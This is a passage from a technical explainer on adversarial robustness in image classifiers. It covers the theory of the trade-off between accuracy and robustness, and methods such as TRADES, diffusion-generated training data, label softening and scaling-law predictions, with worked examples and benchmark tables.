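Nakkiran also attributed the loss of standard accuracy to limited capacity. *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026) describes his proof that, for one problem, a linear classifier's error under attack must approach 100% as its standard error approaches zero. He concluded that robustness conflicts with simplicity, and that a more complex classifier could avoid the loss. Morris and colleagues also describe the result of Tsipras and colleagues as a limit on linear classifiers, but that proof covers every classifier, so extra capacity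 would not help in that case.

### Robust learning needs more examples

Even if an accurate and robust classifier exists, it may be impossible to learn from the available data. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* that robust learning can need far more examples than ordinary learning, even for simple data. This gap holds for every training algorithm and type of model.

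A Gaussian example shows where the extra demand comes from. Suppose an input has 10,000 independent Gaussian features, each with variance 1 and mean $y$, where $y$ is the label, 1 or −1. The two class means are 100 from the origin in opposite directions. A simple learner multiplies each training input by its label and uses the average of the results as its weights. The adversary may move an input by up to 97 in the ℓ2 norm.

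| Training examples | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | almost 100% | almost 0% |
| 10 | almost 100% | 5% |
| 20 | almost 100% | 72% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 99.4% |

The noise in a single example has a length of about 100, the same as the signal, so a direction learned from one example is about 45 degrees off. The class means are still about 71 standard deviations from the boundary, which is far enough to classify unchanged inputs accurately, but an adversary with a radius of 97 can easily cross that distance. Averaging 100 examples increases the distance to 99.5, leaving a margin of 2.5 standard deviations after the attack.

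*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (Kumano, 2026) proves a similar gap for in-context learning, where a network learns a new task from labelled examples in its input without changing its parameters. The networks are linear transformers, which are simplified versions of the transformers used in language models. When the radius leaves only a small margin, they need one example to get within a fixed error of the best possible standard classifier, but they need a number of examples proportional to $\sqrt{d}$ to get equally close to the best robust classifier, where $d$ is the number of features.

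A shortage of examples explains low robust accuracy better than it explains the loss of standard accuracy. In the table, standard accuracy is almost perfect from the first training example. The shortage can explain the loss only if training for robustness that the classifier cannot learn from the data also gives it a decision boundary that classifies unchanged inputs less accurately. Tsipras and colleagues note that in the simple setting of Schmidt and colleagues, unlimited data would give a classifier that is both accurate and robust.

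*The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) reports that extra training data can improve a robust model's standard accuracy, worsen it, or improve it, then worsen it, then improve it again. Chen and colleagues had already proved that more data can widen the gap between robust and ordinary models. On MNIST, Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training improved standard accuracy when the training set was small and reduced it only as the set grew. This is also evidence against explaining the loss as a simple shortage of data.

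Some of the extra examples can be unlabeled. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (Zhai, Cai and colleagues, 2019) splits the expected robust loss into one part for standard accuracy and another for whether predictions stay the same under attack. Training can improve the second part without labels.

### How correct extra examples can increase the error

Adversarial training adds perturbed inputs whose labels are normally still correct. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan et al., 2020) showed that adding such inputs can make predictions on unperturbed data worse. The paper studied linear regression in which many rules fit the training data exactly and training picks the one whose parameters have the smallest ℓ2 norm.

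Suppose the true rule is $y = x_1 + x_2$ and the third feature has no effect. The only training input is $(1, 0, 0)$, with label 1, and the smallest parameters that fit it are $(1, 0, 0)$. If we add the perturbed copy $(0.9, 0.1, 0.1)$, which the true rule also labels 1, the smallest parameters that fit both inputs are $(1, 0.5, 0.5)$.

The new rule has learned half of the second feature's effect, but it has also given the third feature an effect that it should not have. Whether this helps depends on how much each feature varies in new data. If the features are independent with mean 0, the average squared errors are:

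| Training data | Parameters | All variances 1 | Third feature has variance 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original input | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Original and perturbed inputs | (1, 0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 25.25 |

When all features vary equally, training picks a rule by the same measure that determines the error. Raghunathan and colleagues prove that extra correct data cannot increase the standard error in that case. When the third feature varies far more than the others, a small error in its parameter adds a lot to the standard error.

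Accuracy and robustness do not conflict in this example. The true rule fits both inputs, and a suitable additional training example would determine all three parameters. The loss of accuracy comes from having too little data and a poor way of choosing between rules that fit it. Deep networks have no such explicit way of choosing, so the theorem does not show how much of their loss arises this way. It does show that correct labels are not enough to prevent a loss, and Raghunathan and colleagues used the analysis to design a training method that avoids the increase in standard error.

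### Evidence that an accurate and robust classifier exists

Yang and colleagues (2020) argue in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that the image datasets used in this research do not force a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. They call a dataset $r$-separated if any two examples from different classes are at least $2r$ apart. In the four image datasets they measured, $r$ was much larger than the usual attack radius.

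If the full distribution is separated in this way, a simple rule is perfectly accurate and robust at any radius below $r$. The rule finds the closest image that any class could contain and gives the input that image's label. If an adversary moves a cat picture by less than $r$, the original picture is still less than $r$ away, while every possible dog picture is more than $2r - r = r$ away, so the rule still outputs "cat".

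In Goodfellow's MNIST measurements, which leave out the 1s, the smallest ℓ∞ distance between classes was 0.76. If no other possible digits from different classes were closer than that, the rule would work up to a radius of 0.38, which is above the usual training radius of 0.3.

This last condition is the weak point of the argument, because researchers can only measure the images they have. A larger collection could contain a closer pair, or an image that people would not label consistently. Still, the measured distances are well above the usual radii.

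The constructed problem of Tsipras and colleagues does not contradict the theorem, because its Gaussian features overlap and so its classes are not separated. The two sides disagree about whether photographs resemble this kind of data or the separated kind. The measured distances suggest the separated kind, so an unavoidable conflict between accuracy and robustness is unlikely to explain most of the loss at common radii. Tsipras and colleagues anticipated this reply and argued that even if a perfect classifier exists, current networks may depend on non-robust features and lose accuracy when training removes them. They also pointed out that people, the usual example of accurate and robust classifiers, score below networks on some benchmarks.

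A classifier that is both accurate and robust may be hard to learn even if it exists. The nearest-class rule requires every possible image of each class, but a training set contains only a sample. A new cat picture may be closer to a training picture of a dog than to any training picture of a cat. Yang and colleagues also constructed networks that were both accurate and robust on some of the datasets. This shows that a network can represent such a classifier, but not that current training methods would find it with ordinary amounts of data.

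### When robustness costs nothing

When classes overlap, whether robustness costs accuracy depends on how the useful information is spread across the features. Kumano gives an exact condition for a family of Gaussian problems with class means at $\mu$ and $-\mu$, the same covariance in both classes and an ℓ2 adversary whose radius is smaller than the length of $\mu$. If the features are independent and feature $i$ has variance $\lambda_i$, the best weights are

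$$\text{standard: } \frac{\mu_i}{\lambda_i} \qquad\qquad \text{robust: } \frac{\mu_i}{\lambda_i+\tau},$$

where $\tau$ is zero when the radius is zero and grows with it. The standard classifier puts large weights on features with little noise, even if they differ only slightly between classes. Adding $\tau$ reduces that preference, because an adversary can easily overwhelm a small difference.

Kumano proves that a linear transformer with enough layers, adversarially trained on unlimited data, loses no standard accuracy if all the features that carry information about the label have the same variance. Dividing every weight by the same number leaves the predictions unchanged, so the same classifier is best for both standard and robust accuracy. If at least two of these features have different variances, every positive perturbation radius causes some loss of standard accuracy, even with unlimited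 data. If the features are not independent, the same condition applies to the independent directions in the data.

If one feature has mean $2y$ and variance 1, and another has mean $0.2y$ and variance 0.01, a classifier using either one alone is right 97.7% of the time. But the second feature is ten times smaller, which makes it much easier to attack.

| Radius | Classifier | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
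|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Best standard | 99.77% | 98.29% |
| 0.1 | Best robust | 99.65% | 98.70% |
| 1 | Best standard | 99.77% | almost 0% |
| 1 | Best robust | 97.93% | 84.61% |

The standard classifier gives the small feature ten times the weight of the large one. At a radius of 1, the robust classifier gives the small feature about a fifth of the weight of the large one, and loses 1.8 points of standard accuracy. If both features had variance 1, both classifiers would have weights in the ratio 10 to 1, and the robust classifier would lose no standard accuracy. Ilyas and colleagues earlier found a similar effect in a related Gaussian problem, where adversarial training made the classifier less sensitive to directions that help on unchanged data.

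The loss in the table is small at the small radius. Morris and colleagues prove a related result for a much wider range of two-class problems. They compare the most accurate standard classifier with the most robust one, with no restriction on the shape of either boundary. If the standard boundary is smooth, the two classifiers disagree within any bounded region only in a strip whose width is at most proportional to $\varepsilon$. If the standard boundary has corners, the width is at most proportional to $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$.

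Morris and colleagues call this distance geometric accuracy. It is different from standard accuracy, but it limits how much standard accuracy is lost. Near the standard boundary the two labels are almost equally likely, so choosing the less likely one adds little error. Under their assumptions, the extra error in a bounded region is at most proportional to the square of the strip's width. For a smooth boundary this limit is proportional to $\varepsilon^2$, so halving a small radius $\varepsilon$ cuts it to a quarter.

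The guarantee of Morris and colleagues assumes that the probability of each label varies continuously with the input and changes at a definite rate across the boundary. The problem of Tsipras and colleagues breaks this assumption because its first feature takes only two values. The guarantee is also most useful when the perturbation radius is small, whereas Tsipras and colleagues use a radius twice the mean of the weak features, which is large compared with the information those features carry.

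The number of training examples the guarantee requires grows like $\varepsilon^{-Cd}$, with $C$ between 1.5 and 3. For the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image and a radius of 8/255, that number has more than 6,900 digits, ignoring constant factors, whereas CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. A network may need far fewer examples than this, but the theorem does not guarantee that training on a real dataset will find a robust boundary this close to the standard one.

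## How large the accuracy loss is and what reduces it

The size of the loss depends on which ordinary classifier serves as the comparison. Bunzel took the 186 robust networks on RobustBench's norm-limited tracks and compared their standard accuracy with that of several ordinary classifiers, including the most accurate one published for each dataset and one with the same or a similar design. The average gaps, in percentage points, are:

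| Track | Mean standard accuracy of robust networks | Gap to the most accurate | Gap to the same or a similar design | Gap to exactly the same design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 87.5% | 12.0 | 7.6 | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 91.8% | 7.7 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 66.6% | 29.5 | 17.5 | 14.0 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 73.1% | 17.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

The gap to a similar design, which averages 3.5 to 17.5 points, is the best available estimate of what adversarial training itself costs, but it is rough. Bunzel matched 184 of the networks, and for 94 of them he found no published accuracy for the exact design and used a related one. He compared WideResNet-70-16, for example, with the much smaller WideResNet-40-8. Exact matches alone give a gap of 14.0 points on CIFAR-100, but only 10 networks there have one. About a quarter of the robust networks on the main CIFAR-10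 track also had additional training data, which may hide part of the cost. None of the networks is newer than 2024. (Some of the paper's captions contradict its tables, and the figures here follow the tables.)

The MeanSparse network is the most robust on CIFAR-10 in Bunzel's list, with 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack, though an adaptive attack has since lowered that figure. Its standard accuracy is 93.6%, 5.9 points below the best ordinary classifier's 99.5%.

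The ten most robust networks on that track average 93.65% standard accuracy, about 6 points above the average for the whole track. Better data, designs and training methods have therefore raised both standard and robust accuracy. The trade-off appears when these stay fixed and only the emphasis on robustness changes.

### Splitting the robust error

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, divide the robust error, which is 100% minus the robust accuracy, into two parts. An input adds to the robust error if at least one permitted change leaves it with a wrong label. Either the classifier gets the unchanged input wrong, or it gets it right and some change flips the label. No input can do both, so

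$$\text{robust error} = \text{standard error} + \text{boundary error}.$$

The boundary error is the share of inputs that the classifier labels correctly but that the adversary can push across its decision boundary. In the earlier example of ten photographs, the standard error is 10%, the boundary error 40% and the robust error 50%. For the leading CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench, the standard error is 6.3% and the boundary error is 20.0%, so about three quarters of its robust error comes from images that it classifies correctly without an attack.

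Zhang and colleagues give an example in which reducing one error increases the other. The inputs are numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the correct label alternates from one interval of width $\varepsilon$ to the next.

| Classifier | Standard error | Boundary error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the stripes | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Always gives the same label | 50% | 0% | 50% |

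Every input in this example is within $\varepsilon$ of the other class, so the adversary can always flip a correct answer. Photographs appear to be much better separated, so the example shows that accuracy and robustness can conflict, but not how much they do for real images.

### TRADES

Zhang and colleagues replace each of the two errors with a smooth surrogate that is at least as large. With two classes, the label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$, and the sign of a score $s(x)$ is the predicted label. Let $\phi$ be a loss that falls as its input rises and is at least 1 at zero, such as $\log_2(1+e^{-z})$.

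A wrong label means that $s(x)\,y \le 0$, and then $\phi(s(x)\,y)$ is at least 1. The average of this loss is therefore at least the standard error. A change $\delta$ that flips the label makes $s(x)\,s(x+\delta) \le 0$. Dividing this product by a positive number $\lambda$ doesn't alter its sign, so the average of

$$\max_{\delta\in S}\phi\big(s(x)\,s(x+\delta)/\lambda\big)$$

is at least the boundary error. The sum of the two averages is an upper bound on the robust error, and gradient steps can lower it.

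For more than two classes, Zhang and colleagues extend the idea without the same proof. Let $p(x)$ be the network's confidences for all the labels, and let $D$ measure how much two sets of confidences differ. The training method, called TRADES, minimises the average of

$$L(\theta, x, y) + \beta\,\max_{\delta\in S} D\big(p(x),\, p(x+\delta)\big).$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on the unchanged image. The second is large if a permitted change to the image can move the network's output far from its output on the unchanged image. The weight $\beta$ ($1/\lambda$ in the original notation) sets how much the second term counts. PGD training instead uses only the attacked image and compares the network's output on that image with the correct label.

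TRADES also needs a slightly different attack. At $\delta = 0$ the two outputs are identical, so $D$ is at its minimum and its gradient is zero. The attack therefore adds a little random noise before its first step.

To show what $\beta$ does, Zhang and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and attacked them with 20-step PGD at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.031, or about 8/255:

| β | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy | Boundary error |
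|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% | 64.8% |
| 0.4 | 87.9% | 41.5% | 46.4% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% | 42.3% |
| 2 | 85.2% | 48.2% | 37.0% |
| 3 | 83.8% | 49.7% | 34.2% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% | 31.1% |

As $\beta$ grows, each additional point of robust accuracy comes with a larger loss of standard accuracy. Raising $\beta$ from 0.1 to 1 lowered standard accuracy by 4.3 points and raised robust accuracy by 18.2. Raising it from 3 to 5 lowered standard accuracy by 2.1 points and raised robust accuracy by only 1.0, because the boundary error fell by little more than the standard error rose. On MNIST at a radius of 0.1, raising $\beta$ from 0.1 to 5 lowered standard accuracy by only about a quarter of a point and raised robust accuracy by 4.6 points.

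TRADES can achieve higher standard and robust accuracy than PGD training if $\beta$ is chosen well. With a wider network and $\beta = 1$, TRADES reached 88.6% standard accuracy and 49.1% robust accuracy, compared with 87.3% and 47.0% for the network of Mądry and colleagues under the same attack. At $\beta = 6$, TRADES reached 84.9% and 56.6%. Raising the number of attack steps from 20 to 1,000 lowered the robust accuracy at $\beta = 6$ by only 0.2 points, though a different kind of attack might lower it further.

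*New Paradigm of Adversarial Training* (2024) describes a weakness of TRADES. Its second term pulls the network's outputs for the original and altered images together even when the network gets the original wrong. If the network calls a cat a dog, the term rewards it for calling every altered version a dog too. A later method called MART weights images differently depending on whether the network classifies them correctly. This did not clearly improve accuracy in experiments by Lee and colleagues. MART was slightly more accurate than TRADES under PGD (59.1% against 58.5%) but less accurate under a stronger attack (52.2% against 54.1%).

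### Images without labels

The second term of TRADES doesn't contain the label $y$, so it can also be computed on unlabelled images. In 2019, Carmon and colleagues introduced robust self-training, a method that uses such images. They first trained an ordinary classifier on the labelled images, used it to guess labels for a large set of unlabelled ones, and then ran adversarial training on both sets.

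The guessed labels may be wrong, but even a wrongly labelled picture helps train the network not to change its answer when the picture changes slightly. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, robust accuracy under the stronger attack was 54.1% for TRADES and 57.3% for robust self-training. The method still requires a supply of pictures that resemble the task's own images, which may not exist for a specialised subject.

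### Images from a diffusion model

A diffusion model can supply additional training images. It learns to remove noise from images, and can then make a new one by starting from pure noise and removing the noise step by step. If it learns only from the classifier's training set, the method needs no outside images.

Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, used a diffusion model that generates a picture of a requested class, so every picture came with a label. They generated up to 50 million for CIFAR-10, which has only 50,000 training images of its own, and filled 70% to 80% of each training batch with them. They trained with TRADES at $\beta = 5$. The table compares their results with earlier networks of the large design, at a radius of 8/255 under AutoAttack:

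| Network | Generated images | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large, earlier work | none | 85.3% | 57.1% |
| Large, earlier diffusion model | 100 million | 88.7% | 66.1% |
| Smaller, newer diffusion model | 1 million | 91.1% | 63.4% |
| Smaller, newer diffusion model | 20 million | 92.4% | 67.3% |
| Large, newer diffusion model | 1 million | 92.0% | 65.5% |
| Large, newer diffusion model | 50 million | 93.3% | 70.7% |

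Generated images raised both accuracies, whereas a larger $\beta$ raises one while lowering the other. On CIFAR-100, standard accuracy rose from 63.6% to 75.2% and robust accuracy from 34.6% to 42.7%, an even larger gain over the previous best network without outside data. The best CIFAR-10 network also beat the previous best network trained with outside images, which had 92.2% standard and 66.6% robust accuracy.

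The runs with 20 million and 50 million images also trained for longer, at 2,400 and 2,000 epochs, compared with 400 for the runs with 1 million. Wang and colleagues credit the improvement over earlier work to better image quality, although people could not tell the two models' images apart. But the earlier model generated images without being given a class, and their labels had to be guessed afterwards, so more accurate labels may account for some of the gain.

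Wang and colleagues also found that the generated images eliminated robust overfitting, which fits the view that it comes from memorising training images.

### Using the diffusion model's representation

Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, use the diffusion model's internal representation as well as its pictures. To remove noise, the model has to compute features that survive the noise, and a classifier can learn from them. The method adds one term to the training loss:

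$$L_{\text{adv}} - \lambda\,\cos\big(q(g(x+\delta)),\, r(x)\big).$$

$L_{\text{adv}}$ is the adversarial training loss, here TRADES, and $g$ is the classifier's encoder. The vector $r(x)$ is the diffusion model's representation of the unattacked image $x$ with a little noise added, and $q$ is a small network that converts one representation into the format of the other. The cosine is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction, so training pulls the encoder's output on the attacked image towards the diffusion model's output on the unattacked one. The diffusion model stays frozen during training. Neither it nor $q$ is needed afterwards, so the classifier runs as fast as one trained without them.

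The method improved both accuracies in every comparison below. The last row uses a radius of 4/255 and the others 8/255, all under AutoAttack:

| Dataset and network | Generated images | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34-10 | none | 84.6% → 89.2% | 55.3% → 57.7% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 20 million | 92.4% → 93.2% | 67.3% → 67.9% |
| CIFAR-10, ViT-B/2 | 50 million | 94.35% → 95.13% | 71.31% → 72.03% |
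| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-28-10 | 1 million | 68.3% → 69.9% | 35.7% → 36.3% |
| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-B | 4 million | 74.4% → 76.3% | 54.3% → 56.4% |

On CIFAR-10 the gain from alignment was much larger without generated images, probably because the images and the representation used for alignment come from the same diffusion model and provide some of the same information. The overlap is only partial, since generated images concentrated the useful information in fewer independent directions of the classifier's representation, while alignment spread it across more. Huang and colleagues found that preserving 99% of the classifier's standard accuracy required keeping 14 directions after plain adversarial training, 11 with generated images and 42 with the alignment term.

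A control experiment suggests that the diffusion model's training matters, not just the noise. Huang and colleagues trained a network of the same design to classify noisy images and used its representation as the target instead. Robust accuracy was 62.6%, compared with 64.1% with the diffusion target and 63.4% with no target.

### Softer labels for hard images

Lee and colleagues soften the labels of hard images to avoid the loss of standard accuracy that comes from removing them. They train for 90 epochs and record how often the network gets each unchanged image wrong, then rescale this count to a difficulty $d$ between 0 and 1. For the rest of training, the target confidence in the correct label is

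$$1 - (1-\lambda)\,d,$$

where $\lambda$ is the target for the hardest image. If $\lambda$ is 0.8, the target is 100% for the easiest image, 90% for one halfway up the scale and 80% for the hardest.

They tested the method on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255, using a strong combined attack called adaptive auto attack:

| Training | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 87.2% | 51.8% |
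| PGD, hardest 10% of images removed | 86.4% | 52.6% |
| PGD, all labels softened equally | 87.0% | 52.0% |
| PGD, labels softened by difficulty | 87.1% | 54.0% |
| TRADES | 85.7% | 54.1% |
| TRADES, labels softened by difficulty | 85.4% | 55.2% |

Concentrating label softening on hard images raised robust accuracy by 2.2 points with PGD, with almost no loss of standard accuracy. Softening all labels equally, by the same average amount, barely helped, so the gain comes from targeting the hard images. The gain fell to 1.1 points with TRADES and to 0.6 with robust self-training, which already uses extra images. Since generated images eliminate robust overfitting, softer labels may add little to the strongest recent methods.

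### Mixing a robust and an ordinary classifier

Another approach combines the outputs of an ordinary classifier and a robust one with no further training. Bai and colleagues proposed one such method, MixedNUTS, in 2024. Bunzel found that, of the 98 networks on the main CIFAR-10 track, MixedNUTS comes closest to the best ordinary classifier in standard accuracy. It reaches 95.2%, 4.27 points below that classifier.

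A simple weighted average shows both the appeal and the difficulty. Suppose the robust classifier has a weight of 0.6 and the ordinary one 0.4, and the choice is between "cat" and "dog" for a picture of a cat:

| Picture | Robust says cat | Ordinary says cat | Average | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 30% | 99% | 58% | right |
| Attacked | 90% | 0% | 54% | right |
| Attacked | 70% | 0% | 42% | wrong |

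The ordinary classifier corrects the robust classifier's mistake on the unchanged picture. Under attack, however, the ordinary classifier may give a wrong answer with 100% confidence. The mixture is then wrong even when the robust classifier is right, unless the robust classifier's confidence is above 83%.

MixedNUTS therefore transforms the outputs nonlinearly before mixing them. This raises the robust classifier's high confidences and lowers its low ones, which helps if that classifier is usually more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. The user has to run two networks for every image, and the tester has to attack the whole mixture, because an attack on either network alone may miss changes that fool the mixture. The ViT-B/2 network of Huang and colleagues has almost the same standard accuracy, 95.1%, without a second classifier.

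### Larger networks and a predicted ceiling

Larger networks also improve both accuracies. When Wang and colleagues trained with 50 million generated images, their larger network reached 93.3% standard accuracy and 70.7% robust accuracy, compared with 92.3% and 67.2% for their smaller one, though the larger network trained for longer.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, asked how far this could go. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million generated images of varying quality, and fitted the loss with

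$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^a} + \frac{B}{M^b},$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $M$ the number of training images. The other letters are constants that the researchers estimated from the results, with $E$ and $B$ depending on image quality. The two fractions shrink as the network and the dataset grow, but $E$ remains.

According to the formula, the best network of Wang and colleagues was too large for the amount of data it was trained on. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of computation to train a network with 79 million parameters instead of 267 million, and it reached 93.1% standard accuracy and 71.6% robust accuracy. Their largest run produced the leading network on RobustBench's main CIFAR-10 track.

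They also used the formula to predict that robust accuracy would level off near 90%, even with unlimited computation and perfect generated images. Reaching human performance, which they also put at about 90%, would take roughly $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end processors. Their largest run used a little over $10^{21}$, so the prediction extrapolates to almost a billion times more computation. A formula that fits well within the tested range can still be wrong that far outside it, and this one applies only to one family of networks and one training method.

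To compare people with the best network, three members of the research team labelled the 2,629 attacked test images that the network got wrong. They were right on about 64% on average. Assuming they would also get all of the network's 7,371 correct images right, their accuracy on the full 10,000 would be 90.46%. They were about 25 points more accurate on the unattacked versions of the 2,629 images, so the attack, and not just poor image quality, caused many of their mistakes.

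Bartoldson and colleagues judged 727 of these images invalid, meaning that they no longer clearly show their original class. In 39% of the invalid images, most of the people made the same mistake as the network. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy is 79.5% and the estimate for people is 96.5%. The invalid images also weaken the argument that CIFAR-10's classes are too far apart for a radius of 8/255 to matter, because a change of that size can alter what people see in some ambiguous images.

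The human figure is still rough, because all three people tested worked on the study and the attack targeted the network, not them. An attack designed to fool people might lower their accuracy further, so 90% is not their robust accuracy in the sense used for networks.

Progress since 2024 has been slow, as the formula predicted. In early April 2026, Bartoldson and colleagues' network still led its track. Huang and colleagues' best network is 1.7 points less robust but 1.5 points more accurate on unchanged images, and it was trained with a sixth as many generated images. This suggests that better training signals can still reduce the accuracy lost in making a network robust, but both results are too far below the ceiling to test it.

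### Choosing between two classifiers

Which classifier makes fewer errors depends on how often someone attacks it. Let $q$ be the share of inputs that an adversary has altered. A classifier with standard accuracy $a$ and robust accuracy $r$ then has an expected error of

$$(1-q)(1-a) + q(1-r).$$

Take the best ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, with 99.5% standard accuracy, and assume that a strong attack always fools it. The alternative is the leading robust network, with 93.68% and 73.71%. For 10,000 inputs, the expected errors are:

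| Attacked inputs | Ordinary classifier | Robust classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 632 |
| 500 (5%) | 548 | 732 |
| 1,000 (10%) | 1,045 | 832 |

The robust classifier loses 5.82 points on each unchanged input and gains 73.71 on each attacked one. The two make equally many errors when $5.82(1-q) = 73.71q$, which gives

$$q = \frac{5.82}{5.82 + 73.71} \approx 7.3\%.$$

Above that share, the robust classifier makes fewer errors. The threshold is much higher when both classifiers are robust. If we compare the best network from Huang and colleagues with the best from Bartoldson and colleagues, the more robust one makes fewer errors only if attackers have altered more than 46% of the inputs.

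The calculation assumes that every attack stays within the perturbation set and is as strong as AutoAttack. Weaker attacks would raise the first threshold if the ordinary classifier classified some of the attacked inputs correctly. The calculation also treats all errors as equally harmful. If an error on an attacked input is ten times as harmful as one on an unchanged input, the 7.3% threshold falls to about 0.8%.

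## How a robust representation differs from a robust classifier

Robust accuracy measures how often predicted labels are correct under attack, so a tester can use it to evaluate an encoder only after adding a classification head. To evaluate the encoder by itself, the tester has to decide what should stay fixed when an adversary changes the input.

| | Robust classifier | Robust representation |
|---|---|---|
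| What must stay fixed | The label | The vector, or the information it carries |
| Labels needed for the test | Yes | Usually not |
| Success | High robust accuracy | Little change under attack, and enough variation or information for later tasks |

A vector of 2,048 numbers can change in many ways without changing the label, so keeping the whole vector fixed is a stricter requirement than keeping one label out of ten fixed. But testers can check whether the vector stays fixed using unlabelled images, before anyone has chosen a task. The robust features of Ilyas and colleagues are an exception, because their definition uses the label.

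Robustness is also harder to measure in a representation than in a classifier. In *Learning Adversarially Robust Representations via Worst-Case Mutual Information Maximization*, Zhu, Zhang and Evans (2020) found no established measure of a representation's robustness, so they added classification heads to their encoders and reported robust accuracy.

### Stable but useless, unstable but safe

An encoder that returns the same vector for every picture is stable but useless, so stability does not guarantee a robust classifier.

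An unstable encoder can also support a robust classifier. Suppose an input has two entries. The first, $x_1$, is the label, $+1$ or $-1$, and the second, $x_2$, is irrelevant. The encoder returns

$$g(x) = (x_1,\; 100\,x_2),$$

and the adversary may change each entry by up to 0.2. It can move the second output by 20, so the representation is very unstable. But a head that uses only the sign of the first output is always right, because the attack can shrink $x_1$ only from 1 to 0.8, or from −1 to −0.8.

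The same encoder can also have a non-robust head. If the head adds 0.05 times the second output to the first, its score is $x_1 + 5x_2$. For the input $(1, 0)$ the score is 1, and the adversary can lower it by $0.2 + 1.0$, to −0.2, which flips the label.

The size of the movement also depends on the units. If we divide both outputs by 1,000, the largest shift falls from about 20 to about 0.02, but this improves nothing, because a head with weights 1,000 times as large gives the same labels as before. The size of a shift matters only relative to the distances between the vectors the head has to separate.

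A perfectly robust head exists exactly when no permitted changes can give two inputs with different labels the same vector. If they can, the head must give that vector one label, which is wrong for at least one of the inputs. Otherwise, a head can give every reachable vector the label of the inputs that lead to it. The encoder with the factor of 100 meets this condition, but the constant encoder doesn't. Even when the condition is met, the head might need a very complicated boundary, and a linear head works only if flat boundaries separate the reachable vectors by label.

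### Stability of each output

Garg, Sharan and colleagues (2018), in *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features*, proposed looking for stable functions of the input as an easier problem than training a robust classifier. Let $u(x)$ be a single number that an encoder computes from the input. It is robust with tolerance $t$ and failure rate $\gamma$ if

$$\Pr_x\Big[\max_{\delta\in S}|u(x+\delta)-u(x)| \ge t\Big] \le \gamma.$$

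With $t = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.05$, for example, at least 95% of inputs have no permitted change that moves the output by 0.1 or more.

A constant function passes this test, so Garg and colleagues also require the output to vary by a fixed amount across the data. This requirement also stops a function from looking more robust just because it is divided by a large number, since dividing an output by 1,000 divides its variance by a million. Zhu and colleagues object that the definition allows such rescaling, but this is true only of the formula without the variance requirement. In the example above, if $x_2$ varies as much as $x_1$, rescaling both outputs to the same variance makes them equally stable.

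Garg and colleagues also gave a way to build such functions without labels. It links every pair of data points that are at most some threshold apart, then gives each point a number so that linked points get similar numbers while the variance of the numbers stays fixed. Suppose the data form two equal clusters, with points at most $4\varepsilon$ apart within a cluster and at least $10\varepsilon$ apart between clusters, and the threshold is $6\varepsilon$. Every point in one cluster gets the same positive number, and every point in the other gets its negative. An adversary who moves every point by $\varepsilon$ can change a distance by at most $2\varepsilon$. This can't break a link within a cluster or create one between clusters, so the numbers don't change.

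The clusters may have nothing to do with the labels. In a collection of photographs they might be day and night, which doesn't help tell cats from dogs. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that the features aren't guaranteed to be useful, but on MNIST a linear head on 20 of them did better than a small PGD-trained network when the perturbations were large. The test was weak because they made the adversarial examples against the PGD-trained network and reused them on their own classifier.

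It is easier to get a stable function from a robust classifier than the reverse. If a two-class classifier is robust and gives each label to a fair share of inputs, its label, written as $+1$ or $-1$, is a stable function that varies across inputs. If no such function exists for the data, no robust classifier of that kind exists either. For each of the 45 pairs of MNIST digits, Garg and colleagues computed a limit on stability from the images alone. They compared this limit with the error under attack of networks trained to distinguish the two digits, and found a correlation of 0.52 after removing one outlier.

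### Adversarial sensitivity and the margin condition

Nern, Georgi and colleagues (2022), in *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks*, measure the movement of the whole vector. Their adversarial sensitivity score is the average length of the largest shift over $n$ images:

$$\mathrm{AS}(g) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{\delta\in S}\|g(x_i+\delta)-g(x_i)\|_2.$$

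PGD can search for the largest shift as it does for the highest loss, but it needs a random start, as the attack in TRADES does.

Whether a shift changes the label depends on the head. Let $W_j$ be the weights that a linear head uses for label $j$, let $y$ be the label it predicts for $x$, and let $m_j$ be the margin by which the output for $y$ exceeds the output for $j$. If an attack shifts the representation by $v$, the new margin is

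$$m_j + (W_y-W_j)\cdot v \;\ge\; m_j - \|W_y-W_j\|_2\,\|v\|_2.$$

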